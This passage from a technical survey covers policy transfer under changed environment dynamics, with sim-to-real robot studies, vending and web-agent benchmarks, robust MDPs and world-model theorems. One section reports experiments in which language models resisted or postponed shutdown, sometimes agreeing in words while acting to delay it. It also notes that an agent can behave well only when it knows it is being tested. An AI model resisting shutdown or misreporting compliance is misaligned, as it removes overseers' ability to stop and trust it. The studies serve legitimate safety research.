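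For very small changes, the multiplier can be reduced to ½ · 1/(1−λ), or 50 in this example. This is because each visit to a state can reduce the probability of shutdown by at most half the total change in that state's transition probabilities, and the expected number of visits to any one state is at most 1/(1−λ). The smaller multiplier gives a fall of 0.01 in the probability of shutdown, almost exactly the true figure.

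### What the theorems leave out

Gunter and colleagues think agents are extremely unlikely ever to be near-optimal for real-world goals, though they may be in restricted settings such as chess. The first theorem also requires a known reward function. This function must describe what the agent actually pursues, even if the designers wanted something else, and an agent can learn a different goal from the one its developers rewarded. Even with a known reward, the time needed to compute the distance can grow with roughly the fifth power of the number of states.

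The framework assumes that the agent observes its whole state. The first proof does not depend on this assumption, but it makes near-optimality easier to prove. If the agent has only partial information, one can treat its beliefs as states and approximate them with a finite set, but the resulting problem is much larger. The assumption is awkward when comparing testing with deployment, because an agent that knows which of the two it is in can behave well in testing and not in deployment.

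The definition of safety is also lenient. A robot that would otherwise run forever counts as safe with N = 1,000 if each step has a 0.1% chance of a permanent power failure. An agent can also count as safe even if it resists shutdown for a while, or does harm, before it stops.

For language models, the bound b may be so large that the second theorem permits only negligible changes. A more capable model may also represent test inputs and real inputs very differently because it can tell them apart, which increases the measured change. Developers can at least check for this by measuring the distance between embeddings.

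### Shutdown tests in different settings

Gunter and colleagues suggested testing whether agents keep their shutdown behavior under changes too large for the theorems to cover. Biyani, Luyasu and colleagues (2026) provide some evidence in *ShutdownMod*. They inserted shutdown requests into recorded work sessions and presented the sessions to seven language models, which could check a request's signature before deciding what to do. The open-weights model Qwen 3.8 27B failed to comply with 0.9% of requests in software-fixing tasks from SWE-bench Verified and 11.7% in command-line tasks from Terminal-Bench 2.

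Changing how the request arrived had a larger effect. When Biyani and colleagues sent the same requests as unverifiable plain text, Qwen's rate on Terminal-Bench rose to 47.5%, and the rate for Anthropic's Fable 5 rose from 0% to 23.0%. Some of this caution is reasonable, since an unverified request might come from an attacker. When the researchers planted shutdown requests in the files and query results that the models read, Qwen obeyed none of 32, Fable 5 obeyed one, and Gemini 3.1 Pro obeyed 26.

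The wording of instructions matters too. *Revisiting the shutdown problem* (Thorstad, 2026) discusses an experiment by Schlatter and colleagues in which models learned that asking for the next math problem would trigger their shutdown. The three most capable of the thirteen models resisted in 88% to 95% of runs. An instruction to allow shutdown reduced resistance to 0% for GPT-5 and 2% for o3, but only to 72% for Grok 4. In a Google DeepMind follow-up, telling three models how to let the shutdown happen eliminated resistance.

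Thorstad concludes that the experiment is weak evidence of resistance when both the request and its reasons are clear. But if behavior depends this much on wording, good behavior under one set of instructions is also weak evidence of good behavior under another. None of these experiments used Gunter and colleagues' distance to measure the changes, so they do not test the theorem.

In 18.5% of the non-compliant responses that Biyani and colleagues categorized from recorded sessions with software developers, the model agreed to stop and didn't ask for more time, but selected the action that postpones shutdown. The models may have misunderstood the interface, but a monitor that read only their words would still have counted these responses as compliant.

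## Trained agents in changed simulators, on robots and on websites

Researchers can calculate the best policy for a two-state machine after a change and compare the old policy with it. Nobody knows the best policy for a robot hand or an agent that uses websites, so researchers often report only how far the old policy's return falls. The return can fall even when the old policy is still optimal, as with the machine that breaks more often.

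Estimating the loss requires a second agent, ideally one trained in the new environment. The best policy there does at least as well as that agent, so the amount by which the agent outperforms the old policy is a lower bound on the loss.

### A shortcut that exists only in the simulator

In *Support-Constrained RL Enables Real-World Policy Improvement without Real-World Experience*, Yu, Huey and colleagues (2026) try to improve a robot's policy using only a simulator. They treat the simulator and the real world as two MDPs that differ only in their dynamics. In a five-state example, the simulator's shortest path to the goal crosses a state where the agent gets stuck in the real world.

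Suppose that reaching the goal gives a reward of 1, the short path takes two steps, a detour takes three, and γ is 0.9. In the simulator the short path is worth 0.9 and the detour 0.81, so the optimal policy takes the short path. In the real world the short path is worth 0 and the detour is still worth 0.81, so that policy loses 0.81, even though the action gap in the simulator was 0.09.

The robot experiments test a method called SCORE on an arm with a multi-fingered hand, in eight tasks such as screwing in a lightbulb or picking a credit card off a shelf. They start from a base policy that imitates human demonstrations on the real robot. Its network turns random noise into an action, so different noise can produce different actions in the same situation. SCORE freezes this network and trains a second policy in the simulator to choose the noise. The second policy can also add a small correction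 to the resulting action. This keeps the agent close to actions that the base policy might have taken.

The table gives average success rates for SCORE and several alternatives.

| Training method | Simulator | Robot |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation only | 1.8% | 37.8% |
| Unconstrained learning in the simulator | 61.8% | 17.8% |
| Learning with a penalty for departing from the demonstrations | 62.4% | 26.9% |
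| Learning small corrections to the imitated actions | 68.3% | 59.5% |
| Learning to choose the noise | 76.1% | 79.2% |
| SCORE | 76.2% | 89.9% |

The simulator is deliberately harder than the real tasks, with random changes in weight and friction and usually a wider range of starting positions. This is why the imitating policy does so much better on the robot than in simulation. The unconstrained policy does much worse on the robot, even though the real tasks are easier.

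Yu and colleagues did not train an agent by reinforcement learning on the robot itself, so the best achievable success rate is unknown. But on four tasks, SCORE succeeded in every trial, while the unconstrained policy succeeded in 50%, 0%, 35% and 37.5% of them. Averaged over all eight tasks, the unconstrained policy falls at least 72 percentage points short of the best achievable rate, though this figure is subject to sampling error because each task had only 8 to 24 trials.

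The theoretical argument for constraining the agent assumes that all policies the robot can really carry out rank in the same order in the simulator and in the real world. Bhamidipaty and colleagues' inversion theorem implies that this assumption is very demanding. In the cube-pinching task, the policy that only chose the noise did slightly better than SCORE in the simulator (97.6% against 96.6%) but worse on the robot (75% against 100%). A developer who chose between them by simulator score would have picked the policy that did worse on the robot.

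### Three reasons for a poor result

A policy that was optimal in the old environment becomes suboptimal only if some other action is now better. A trained agent may also do badly because its policy was never optimal, or because its neural network handles unfamiliar inputs poorly.

The unconstrained policies in Yu and colleagues' experiments show why it helps to check first how well a policy performs in the old environment. In two tasks, placing a plate in a rack and pouring a ball into a cup, these policies never succeeded even in the simulator, so their failure on the robot is not evidence about the effect of the change in dynamics. In the other six tasks, their average success rate fell from 82.4% in the simulator to 23.8% on the robot.

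Testing two policies in both environments gives stronger evidence. In cup grasping, the unconstrained policy beat the imitating policy 57.9% to 3.8% in the simulator. On the robot, the unconstrained policy never succeeded, while the imitating policy succeeded in 46.7% of trials. Poor training alone cannot explain this reversal, because neither policy changed between the two tests.

Either the dynamics or the inputs could still be the cause, because the robot uses a real depth camera while the simulator samples points from ideal shapes. In some tasks, the robot's behavior suggests that the dynamics were the cause. In the lightbulb task, the unconstrained policy twisted so hard that it pulled the lamp's stand off the table. When pushing a ball into a goal, it struck the table and trapped the ball in a way that works only with the simulator's contact physics. Its success rate on that task was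 91.1% in the simulator and 20% on the robot.

Changing what an agent sees without changing the dynamics isolates the effect of unfamiliar inputs. Yu and colleagues nearly did this by placing extra cubes on the table in the bottle-grasping task. The SCORE policy trained without the cubes failed, although the right way to grasp the bottle had presumably hardly changed. A policy trained with the cubes in the simulator succeeded in 56% of trials, all on one side of the workspace.

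When a carrot replaced the bottle, the old policy succeeded in 22% of trials, while a policy retrained for the carrot succeeded in 67%. Keeping the old policy thus lowered the success rate by at least 45 percentage points. But a carrot looks and handles differently from a bottle, so this test can't separate the effect of appearance from that of handling.

A change in the dynamics can also give the agent unfamiliar inputs by taking it to states it never visited in training. An optimal policy includes a good action for those states, but a network may not have learned one. One could check for this by training another agent under the old dynamics from a much wider range of starting states. If that agent does well in the new environment, the old best actions are still good.

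Demonstrations that covered a wider range of situations made a large difference in cube pinching. Yu and colleagues trained two base policies on 110 demonstrations each, 70 of which were the same for both. The remaining 40 showed more clean grasps for the first policy, and recoveries from misses and drops for the second. After training in the simulator, the first policy succeeded in 40% of trials and the second succeeded in all of them.

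### A fleet of vending machines

Parikh, Levin-Konigsberg and colleagues (2026), in *Exploration & Experimentation with a Misspecified Simulator*, avoid two of the three causes by calculating the old policy exactly. That policy is optimal in the simulator the operator used to plan, and it is a table of order quantities, with no neural network. If another strategy earns more after the change, the old orders are no longer optimal.

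The study simulates 999 vending machines in nine zones over 1,024 days. Each day the operator chooses one of six order quantities for each machine. Demand at a machine is low, medium or high, but the operator observes only sales. The change alters how common each level of demand is, either in two zones or in all nine.

The table shows how much more the better strategies earned than the old policy. The figures for perishable stock cover cases where demand in the two zones rises above what the old policy stocks, so the operator can't tell from sales data how much more it could have sold.

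| | Change in two zones | Change in all nine zones |
|---|---|---|
| Unsold stock keeps for four more days | at most 1% | about 3% |
| Unsold stock keeps for one more day and costs more to discard | 12% to 18% at most speeds of change | 72% (median over speeds) |

The old policy already fills the machines almost to capacity when stock keeps well, so reacting to higher demand gains little. If stock spoils quickly, the old policy orders cautiously, and once demand rises it earns only 58% as much as the better strategy. The old policy's loss compared with the optimal policy is at least as large as these gains, because no strategy is given the new demand in advance.

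Small randomized trials of other order quantities produce the 72% gain. Recalibrating the simulator from ordinary sales data gains only 51%, partly because the estimates lag behind a continuing change. But looking for improvements lowers returns when demand has not changed. With perishable stock, the trials then lose about 2% of the old policy's value in most cases. Thompson sampling, which acts on random guesses about each action's value and so keeps trying alternatives at every machine, earned 87% to 96% less than the old policy.

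### Simulated robots with altered bodies

Many researchers test transfer on simulated walking and running robots whose joints or limbs they modify. In *Dual-Robust Cross-Domain Offline Reinforcement Learning Against Dynamics Shifts*, Qiao, Yang and colleagues (2026) trained a policy for Hopper, a one-legged robot, on recordings from the normal robot and from one with restricted joints. At three levels of joint restriction, the policy's return was 17.9%, 40.9% and 72.4% lower than on the normal robot.

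A policy trained with only a tenth of the recordings from the normal robot lost 56.2%, 77.3% and 86.5% of its return. The best achievable return on a restricted robot doesn't depend on how much data an agent learned from, so the restriction alone cannot explain the difference between the two policies. Qiao and colleagues attribute the difference to overfitting to the recorded dynamics. The test included no agent trained for the restricted robots, so it does not show how much of the loss was avoidable.

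In *Cross-Domain Policy Adaptation via Value-Guided Data Filtering* (2023), Xu, Bai and colleagues created eight new environments by restricting the joints or changing the limb sizes of four simulated robots. Policies trained on the original robots barely worked in these environments. For comparison, the researchers trained agents from scratch on the modified robots for a million steps.

Even the agents trained from scratch do not show the best achievable performance. Xu and colleagues' method matched or beat them in four of the eight environments, though it used only 100,000 steps on the modified robot, along with a million on the original. The method learns from a transition on the original robot only if the resulting state has about the same value as the state the modified robot would probably have reached. This follows the earlier principle that a change in dynamics matters only as far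 as it changes expected values.

In a second experiment, agents had recordings from the original robot and could take 100,000 steps on the modified one. The table compares the best of three methods for training these agents with a policy transferred unchanged.

| Modified robot | Transferred policy | Best adapted agent |
|---|---|---|
| Half-cheetah, restricted back thigh | 1,128 | 5,761 |
| Half-cheetah, no thighs | 361 | 3,910 |
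| Hopper, restricted hips | 155 | 2,785 |
| Hopper, short feet | 399 | 3,060 |
| Walker, restricted right thigh | 1,453 | 3,743 |
| Walker, no right thigh | 975 | 3,293 |

The transferred policies earned 6% to 39% of what the adapted agents earned. These results don't show how much of that gap the change caused. The recordings came from partly trained agents, so the policies may have been far from optimal on the original robots too.

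### Websites that change

*SkillShift-Bench* (Chen, Zhou and Li, 2026) studies web agents that learn reusable skills, such as a short program for finding a product. The agents learn on one version of a site and then work on another version or theme. The 355 tasks run on copies of GitLab, Magento and WordPress, and each task keeps the same goal and success test when the site changes. In other conditions, the layout and page code change, or pop-up windows block the agent's clicks.

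The table shows success rates for four methods of learning skills, averaged over three language models.

| Method | Original site | Original site with pop-ups | New version | New version with pop-ups |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASI | 53.7% | 24.4% | 41.8% | 15.8% |
| AWM | 50.1% | 22.5% | 41.3% | 16.9% |
| WALT | 46.8% | 25.5% | 41.2% | 19.1% |
| SkillWeaver | 35.1% | 15.6% | 17.8% | 9.7% |

Chen and colleagues checked by hand that every task could be solved in every condition. The best possible success rate is therefore always 100%, and we can measure how far an agent falls short of it without retraining an agent. ASI, which stores its skills as Python programs, fell 46 points short on the original site and 84 points short on the new version with pop-ups, so more than half of the final shortfall was present before the site changed.

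A pop-up changes which action is best, because the agent must close it before it can click the button behind it. A new layout mainly tests how well an agent handles unfamiliar inputs, and on the original site it lowered ASI's success rate by 5 points, compared with 29 for pop-ups. A new layout may also change which actions work, because a stored skill that looks for a button by its old name in the page code may fail.

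Outdated skills can explain only a small part of the fall. On the new version with pop-ups, ASI agents used a stored skill about once in 20 tasks. They mostly chose their actions one at a time, so the fall came mainly from how the language models responded to the pop-ups.

Chen and colleagues also let ASI learn new skills on the new version of Magento. With an altered layout, the new skills had a success rate of 35.1%, compared with 36.8% for the old skills. With pop-ups, the rates were 14.9% for the new skills and 16.7% for the old. These differences are about as large as the variation between repeated runs.

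They argue that skills learned in advance cannot include a way to deal with a pop-up that appears later. But the new learning took place without pop-ups or altered layouts. An agent that had met pop-ups in training might have learned to close them, so the experiment does not show what retraining under the test conditions could achieve. Even without new skills, ASI's average success rate with one of the models rose from 37.9% to 41.3% when the agent compared two candidate actions and checked which could work on the current page.

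### Similar states, different actions

Optimal policies for different dynamics often have more in common than these results suggest. In *State Regularized Policy Optimization on Data with Dynamics Shift*, Xue, Cai and colleagues (2023) found that optimal policies visit similar states in many environments with similar structures but different dynamics. An agent balancing an inverted pendulum, for example, spends most of its time near the upright position at low speed, whether gravity is 5 or 10. Likewise, a video service may need to recommend different videos to different users, but the best outcome in each case is a user who likes the videos and keeps watching.

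The reason is easiest to see when each action in a given state has only one possible result and rewards depend only on the states. Choosing an action then means choosing the next state. If two environments offer the same next states from every state, their best paths are identical, even if the agent needs different actions to follow them. For example, if someone swaps the left and right keys of a game, the best route stays the same, but a player who presses the same keys as before goes the wrong way. The optimal policies for the two environments can therefore visit the same states even when the old policy fails completely in the new environment.

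Xue and colleagues use this similarity to combine data from different dynamics. Their method estimates which states good policies visit and trains a new policy to maximize reward while visiting similar states. It doesn't copy those policies' actions because they might be wrong under the new dynamics. They report that it made several existing methods much more data-efficient and improved their overall performance.

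The machine from earlier sections shows how this can help. At a breakdown rate of 0.1, the optimal policy spends 91.7% of its discounted time in Working. If the rate rises to 0.4 and the owner still always runs the machine hard, the share falls to 73.5%. Running it hard only a quarter of the time would bring the share back to 91.7%. This policy is worth 7.80, compared with 7.35 for the old policy and 8 for the best one, so matching the old states recovers about two-thirds of the loss.

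The same rule prevents any improvement if the breakdown rate falls from 0.4 to 0.1. Under the old optimal policy, always running gently, the machine is always in Working. An owner who insists on matching this exactly must keep running the machine gently and earns 8 instead of 9.17.

A more basic problem arises when the agent can no longer reach some of the states. Xue, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *Policy Regularization on Globally Accessible States in Cross-Dynamics Reinforcement Learning*, illustrate it with a grid in which an agent must reach a goal without entering lava. One block of lava can be in any of several rows. Moving it changes the best route, so copying the states from one layout can mislead an agent in another. Their practical example is a car that may be able to cross intersections safely at high speed in light traffic but not in dense traffic.

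They therefore match only states that some policy can reach under all the dynamics considered. Instead of requiring the same next states everywhere, they allow an agent to take a limited number of extra steps to reach a state, provided that these steps have little effect on its reward. Their bound on the loss is

(2R + 6λ + 2εr) / (1−γ)

Here R limits the effect of the extra steps, λ is the rate at which the reward can change with the action, r is the largest reward, and ε measures how much the states the policy visits differ from those it should match. The bound grows linearly with the effective horizon, whereas the bound in the usual simulation lemma grows quadratically. But matching only the shared states may discourage an agent from using a good route that exists under some of the dynamics but not others.

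### Dynamics that respond to the policy

In all these experiments, the environment changes independently of the agent, but the agent's own behavior can also cause the change. Parikh and colleagues construct an example with two actions, in which each use of the usual action makes the other one more rewarding. If the other action starts out worse by 1 and gains 0.1 each time, the two are equally good after 10 uses. The agent never detects this, because the reward of its usual action stays the same.

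Over 111 periods, the best plan is to use the usual action for the first 60 and then switch. By then the other action is better by 5 per period, so an agent that never switches loses 255 over the remaining 51 periods. This loss grows roughly with the square of the time left after the two actions become equally good. If the agent could observe the hidden quantity that its actions change, that quantity would be part of the state, and the dynamics would be the same throughout.

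Other people may also react to the policy as a whole. Research on performative prediction studies a related problem, in which using a predictive model changes the data. Suppose a supplier keeps sending good bearings to an owner who runs the machine hard half the time, but sends cheaper ones to an owner who always runs it hard, which raises that owner's breakdown rate from 0.1 to 0.2. Always running the machine hard is still the best response to a rate of 0.2, so retraining would leave the policy unchanged, with a value of 8.475. But running it hard half the time would keep the rate at 0.1 and have a value of 8.612.

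If the cheaper bearings raised the rate to 0.4, retraining might never settle on one policy. The owner would switch to running the machine gently, the supplier would send good bearings again, the rate would fall back to 0.1, and running the machine hard would again be the best response.

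## A machine with an unknown breakdown rate: one policy for several dynamics

Suppose the breakdown rate p is fixed, but the owner knows only that it is either 0.1 or 0.4. Repairs always succeed and γ = 0.9. The two rates lie on either side of the threshold of 0.278, so no fixed rule is optimal at both.

| | Value at p = 0.1 | Value at p = 0.4 | Loss at p = 0.1 | Loss at p = 0.4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
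| Always hard | 9.174 | 7.353 | 0 | 0.647 |
| Always gentle | 8 | 8 | 1.174 | 0 |

An owner who wants the highest guaranteed value should choose "gentle", which is worth 8 at either rate, while "hard" guarantees only 7.353. Mixing the two doesn't help, because at p = 0.4 running the machine hard at all brings the value below 8.

An owner could instead try to keep the largest possible loss small, a criterion known as minimax regret. Of the two fixed rules, this one favors "hard", which loses at most 0.647. Here mixing does help. If the owner runs the machine hard with probability θ at each step, its value is (8 + 2θ)/(1 + 0.9pθ), and subtracting this from the optimal values gives the losses:

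loss at p = 0.1: 1.174(1−θ)/(1 + 0.09θ)

loss at p = 0.4: 0.88θ/(1 + 0.36θ)

As θ rises, the first falls and the second grows, so the larger of the two is smallest where they are equal. Both are 0.438 at θ = 0.607.

Tossing a biased coin once and sticking to the result is slightly better. Choosing "always hard" with probability 0.645 gives an expected loss of 0.417 at either breakdown rate. At p = 0.4, running the machine hard half the time loses 0.373, more than half of the 0.647 lost by always running it hard. This is because an owner who always runs it hard spends more time on repairs and so makes fewer than twice as many hard runs.

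### Training on random dynamics

Robotics engineers often use *domain randomization*, in which the simulator picks new values for friction, weights and other properties in each training episode. The agent learns to maximize its average reward across these values. If a share w of the episodes have p = 0.1, "always hard" has an average value of 7.353 + 1.821w, which exceeds 8 when w is above 0.355.

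With equal shares, an agent without memory should therefore learn to run the machine hard. It averages 8.264 but loses 0.647 whenever p is 0.4. Adding the second environment to the training does not change its behavior unless the designer draws p = 0.4 in more than 64.5% of episodes.

If the designer can list the candidate MDPs and their weights, a planner can calculate the same average without simulating episodes. It can also use the list to find the policy with the best worst case. Random sampling makes this harder because it may seldom draw a rare but damaging environment.

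### Robust MDPs

A *robust* MDP replaces the next-state distribution for each state and action with a set of possible distributions, 𝒫(s,a). The aim is to maximize the value under the worst of them. Asadi, Chatterjee and colleagues (2026), in *Strongly Polynomial Time Complexity of Policy Iteration for L∞ Robust MDPs*, trace the standard theory to two works from 2005, one by Iyengar and one by Nilim and El Ghaoui. Both presented a robust form of value iteration, which applies the worst-case Bellman operator repeatedly:

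(TQ)(s,a) = r(s,a) + γ min Σ P(s′|s,a) · max Q(s′,a′)

The minimum runs over all distributions in 𝒫(s,a).

This operator is still a contraction with factor γ. For any two Q-functions Q₁ and Q₂, if P₂ is the worst distribution for Q₂, then the minimum for Q₁ is at most what P₂ gives for Q₁, which exceeds what P₂ gives for Q₂ by at most ‖Q₁ − Q₂‖. The rest of the proof is the same as for the ordinary operator. The operator therefore has a single fixed point, and the greedy policy for it is optimal for the worst case.

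The worst breakdown rate is always 0.4, since a working machine is worth more than a broken one. At the fixed point, "gentle" is worth 8 and "hard" is worth 1 + 0.9 × (0.6 × 8 + 0.4 × 7.2) = 7.912, so the operator chooses "gentle".

*Markov Decision Processes under Model Uncertainty* (Neufeld, Sester and Šikić, 2023) proves the contraction for continuous states too, under continuity and growth conditions, and applies the method to portfolios of S&P 500 stocks. The robust strategies did better than comparable ordinary ones when the market was volatile or falling.

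### When the uncertainties are linked

The operator takes the worst distribution separately for each state and action. This is correct only if the uncertainty is *rectangular*, meaning that every combination of the individual possibilities can occur.

Suppose the owner knows that either the breakdown rate has doubled to 0.2 or the success rate of repairs has halved to 0.5, but not both. As in the earlier example, "always hard" stays optimal after either change alone but not after both. The worst-case operator combines the two changes, even though the owner has ruled out that combination, and therefore selects "gentle", which loses 0.475 in one case and 0.594 in the other.

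*Dynamic Programming—Compatible Uncertainty Sets in Robust Markov Decision Processes* (Grand-Clément, Si and Wang, 2024) explains that with an arbitrary uncertainty set, even finding the worst-case value of a given policy can be NP-hard, and the best policy may have to depend on the history.

A milder condition requires independence only between states, so the uncertainties about different actions in the same state can be linked. Suppose exactly one of two doors is locked. An agent that always tries the same door may never get through, while one that picks at random succeeds half the time. A fixed-point equation still works, but the minimum has to cover all actions in the state together, and the best policy may choose actions at random.

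Grand-Clément and colleagues prove that, in general, only rectangular uncertainty sets work with such equations. If rewards don't depend on the next state, some non-rectangular sets also work, but for each of them one can construct a rectangular set that gives the same results.

### The price of caution

Neufeld and Sester (2025), in *Bounding the Difference Between the Values of Robust and Non-Robust Markov Decision* *Problems*, bound the difference between the optimal value in the true environment and the robust value. Their uncertainty set contains all dynamics within a transport distance ε of an estimate, for every state and action, and the truth must lie in this set. Let L limit how fast the reward changes with the states and the action, and K how fast the true next-state distribution changes with the state and the action. If K is below 1/γ, the difference is at most

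2Lε(1+γ) / ((1−γ)(1−γK))

The bound is half as large if the estimate is exactly right. It doesn't depend on the number of states. It also limits the loss from using the robust policy, because that policy's value in the true environment is at least the robust value.

For the machine, we set the distance between the two states to 1, and likewise between the two settings. An estimate of p = 0.25 with ε = 0.15 covers both candidate rates. If the true rate is 0.1, then L = 1 and K = 0.1, and the bound is 6.26, while the actual difference is 2.11.

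The robust choice is now "hard", although it was "gentle" when only the breakdown rate under hard running was uncertain. The uncertainty set now allows the same error everywhere, so in the worst case gentle running also breaks the machine in 15% of steps and repairs fail 15% of the time. "Always hard" is then worth 7.06 and "always gentle" 6.92. A larger uncertainty set therefore doesn't always make the policy gentler on the machine.

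### Counting breakdowns

An owner who insists on a guaranteed value of 8 can never run the machine hard, because a single hard run loses 0.088 if p is 0.4. The owner therefore never finds out what p is. Allowing a small loss makes it possible to learn p.

Suppose the owner starts by running the machine hard and switches permanently to running it gently if any of the first three runs ends in a breakdown. If none does, the owner keeps running it hard.

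If p is 0.4, each hard run costs 0.088. The second run takes place only if the machine survives the first, which has probability 0.6, and discounting multiplies this by 0.9. The three runs therefore have weights of 1, 0.54 and 0.292. With a weight of 0.157 the machine survives all three, and the owner wrongly keeps running it hard, which loses 0.647. The total loss is

0.088 × 1.832 + 0.157 × 0.647 = 0.263

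If p is 0.1, the hard runs cost nothing, but an unlucky breakdown makes the owner give up the better setting and lose 1.174 from then on. A breakdown has probability 0.1, and the owner is back in Working two steps later, which gives a factor of 0.1 × 0.81 = 0.081. Adding up the three runs gives

0.081 × (1 + 0.81 + 0.656) × 1.174 = 0.235

So this simple rule loses at most 0.263, compared with 0.438 for the best rule that ignores the past.

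Some loss is unavoidable because the owner has no information about the breakdown rate on the first step. If the owner runs the machine hard with probability h on that step, the loss is at least 0.117(1−h) at one rate and at least 0.088h at the other. For any h, at least one of these bounds is 0.050 or more.

Learning helps more over a longer horizon. At γ = 0.99, the best mixture without memory loses 5.03 at either rate. An owner who switches for good at the third breakdown, if it comes within the first 13 hard runs, loses 1.29 when p is 0.1 and 1.23 when p is 0.4. The probability of a wrong conclusion falls exponentially with the number of test runs, so the test needs to lengthen only logarithmically with the effective horizon, while the loss without memory grows in proportion to the horizon.

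All of this depends on being able to repair the machine. In the earlier example of the well-paid post, the first failure is permanent, so an agent that waits for a failure before switching learns too late.

### What the memory must contain

*What Must Generalist Agents Remember?* (Yamin, Deka and colleagues, 2026) studies agents that face one of several hidden environments. Suppose two of these environments require different actions in the same state, and every near-optimal policy is likely to reach that state. The paper proves that if an agent is near-optimal in both environments, its memory in that state must differ between them at least most of the time.

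More precisely, let g be the smallest loss from a wrong action in that state, ρ the least probability with which near-optimal policies reach it, and t and t′ the times at which they do so in the two environments. If the agent is within ε of optimal in both, the total variation distance between its memory contents is at least

1 − ε/(ργ^t g) − ε/(ργ^t′ g)

This holds for any kind of memory, including a neural network's internal state. But the agent doesn't need to remember the dynamics in detail. The machine's owner, for example, needs only enough information to choose between two settings.

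The hidden environment makes the problem a partially observable MDP, in which the agent can't see the whole state. An ideal agent tracks the probability of each candidate breakdown rate. If both rates are equally likely at first, a breakdown on the first run makes p = 0.4 four times as likely as p = 0.1, while a successful run makes p = 0.1 one and a half times as likely as p = 0.4. *Planning under Distribution Shifts with Causal POMDPs* (2026) extends this to planning with joint beliefs about the state and the environment, and shows that standard planning methods for partially observable problems still apply over a finite horizon.

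Once the owner's belief about the breakdown rate is part of the state, the two environments become one MDP with known dynamics. The best policy for this MDP is optimal on average over the two rates, but at either rate it can do worse than the best policy for an owner who knew the rate from the start.

### Keeping the old values or planning again

An agent trained at p = 0.1 might keep only its Q-function, with values of 9.174 for "hard" and 9.057 for "gentle". If it never updates these values, it will keep running the machine hard whatever happens.

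An agent that updates its estimates from experience can make a different mistake. Suppose the breakdown rate rises to 0.2, where "hard" is still best. As breakdowns accumulate, the agent's estimate for "hard" falls toward 8.475. Its estimate for "gentle" stays at 9.057 because it hasn't tried "gentle" recently, so the agent switches to "gentle". It returns to "hard" only after enough gentle runs have lowered the outdated estimate.

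An agent that also keeps a model can avoid this detour. It updates the breakdown rate in the model and replans, which corrects the values of both settings at once. This also works if repairs become slower.

Planning again doesn't ensure that the agent collects the right data, though. Suppose it estimates p as the share of its hard runs that ended in a breakdown. If the first run breaks the machine, the estimate is 1, so the agent switches to "gentle" and never observes p again. At a true rate of 0.1, this happens to one agent in ten. Starting the count at one breakdown in ten runs would help, because the estimate would then need at least three more breakdowns to exceed the threshold.

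### Does adapting well require a causal model?

So far the agent has used a model to adapt. In *Robust agents learn causal world models*, Richens and Everitt (2024) prove that, conversely, if an agent does well under a large enough family of changes to its environment, its choices contain enough information to reconstruct an approximate causal model of that environment.

We can infer the machine's usual breakdown rate in hard runs, p, without being told it, from when an optimal owner switches to "gentle". Suppose we tell the owner that an outside fault will now break the machine in a fraction m of hard runs, on top of the usual breakdowns. The total breakdown rate becomes m + (1−m)p, and the owner switches when this passes 0.278. If the switch happens at m = 0.198, then p must be 0.1.

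Richens and Everitt do the same for every variable that affects the outcome. They mix two changes in varying proportions and find the proportion at which the best decision flips, which gives an equation for an unknown probability. From these equations they can also work out which variables cause which. For example, an agent that keeps making good umbrella decisions after someone tampers with its barometer must treat the barometer as a sign of rain rather than a cause.

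If the agent's decisions are optimal, the reconstruction is exact for almost all problems. The exceptions resemble the earlier changes with D = 0, because some variable affects the outcome without affecting its expected value. If the agent loses a small amount of reward, the error in the reconstructed probabilities grows in proportion to the loss. A good causal model is also enough to find good policies after such changes.

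The assumptions are strong:

- The agent must do well under all "local" changes, which alter a variable's value without reference to other variables, and under all random mixtures of them.
- The best decision must depend on the environment's probabilities.
- The agent's decision must not affect the environment variables that determine its reward. This rules out ordinary MDPs, including the machine. Ceriscioli and Mohan (2025), in *Agents Robust to Distribution Shifts Learn Causal World Models Even Under Mediation*, remove this restriction and show how to apply the result to partially observable MDPs.

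The theorem also assumes that the agent is told what has changed. The Alignment Forum post *summary of robust agents learn causal world model* objects that real agents have to find this out through their senses. Richens and Everitt answer that adapting to a known change is easier than adapting to an unknown one, so the harder task requires any knowledge that the easier one does. This is a good answer for agents that meet the performance condition, but an agent that needs three trial runs after every change may lose too much to meet it.

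The post also objects to the phrase "world model". The theorem shows that an outside observer can reconstruct a model from the agent's choices, but not that the agent contains a separate component that it consults when planning. A lookup table with the right decision for every change would also satisfy the theorem.

### Many goals in one environment

Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025), in *General agents contain world models*, keep the dynamics fixed and vary the goal instead. They consider an agent that can pursue any sequence of up to n subgoals, or any choice between such sequences, and whose probability of success is always at least 1−δ times the best possible. They prove that one can recover each transition probability P from the agent's choices with an error of at most

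√(2P(1−P) / ((n−1)(1−δ)))

We can recover the machine's breakdown rate by offering the agent a choice between two goals. It can press a green button and then aim for at most k breakdowns in 20 hard runs, or press a red button and then aim for more than k. The agent can't influence how many runs end in a breakdown, so it can only pick the more likely goal. At p = 0.1, a perfect agent presses red for k = 1 and green for k = 2. At p = 0.4, it switches from red to green between k = 7 and k = 8. Dividing the switching point by 20 gives the breakdown rate.

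These goals have a depth of 41, two for each run and one for the button. For a perfect agent, the error is then at most 0.067 at p = 0.1 and 0.110 at p = 0.4, which is small enough to tell the two rates apart.

The result is much weaker for rare events. At p = 0.001, the bound is 0.007, seven times the probability. Reducing the bound to half the probability would take goals with a depth of about 8,000. An agent can therefore be competent at fairly long tasks without its behavior revealing much about a rare failure. If the failure is permanent, the theorem doesn't apply, because it assumes that the agent can get from any state to any other.

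Purely short-sighted agents don't need to know the transition probabilities. Richens and colleagues construct an agent that is optimal for all goals concerning only the next state, but whose policy gives no information about those probabilities. Similarly, an owner with γ at or below 0.25 runs the machine hard at every breakdown rate, so watching that owner reveals nothing about p. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) also finds that longer goals require more precise estimates, while one-step goals don't require an accurate model.

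Richens and colleagues tested their method on agents trained in a random environment with 20 states and 5 actions. Every agent failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption. Even so, the average error of the recovered model was roughly inversely proportional to the square root of the goal depth at which the agent still did well on average.

### How general does the agent have to be?

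*World Models in Pieces* (Lu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) argues that assuming uniform competence is unrealistic. It proves that, for any δ below 1, a suboptimal deterministic agent without memory falls short of the required success rate on some goal, possibly a very deep one. This doesn't contradict the 2025 theorem, which fixes the maximum depth n in advance, but it means that letting n grow for the same imperfect agent can't make the recovered model arbitrarily accurate.

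They propose testing one transition at a time, with goals whose best success rate depends only on that transition. An agent may then pass on the transitions that matter to a task, such as logging in to a website, and fail on others. However, their certification procedure requires the true transition probability as an input, so a tester can use it to check an agent against known dynamics but not to certify an estimate of unknown ones.

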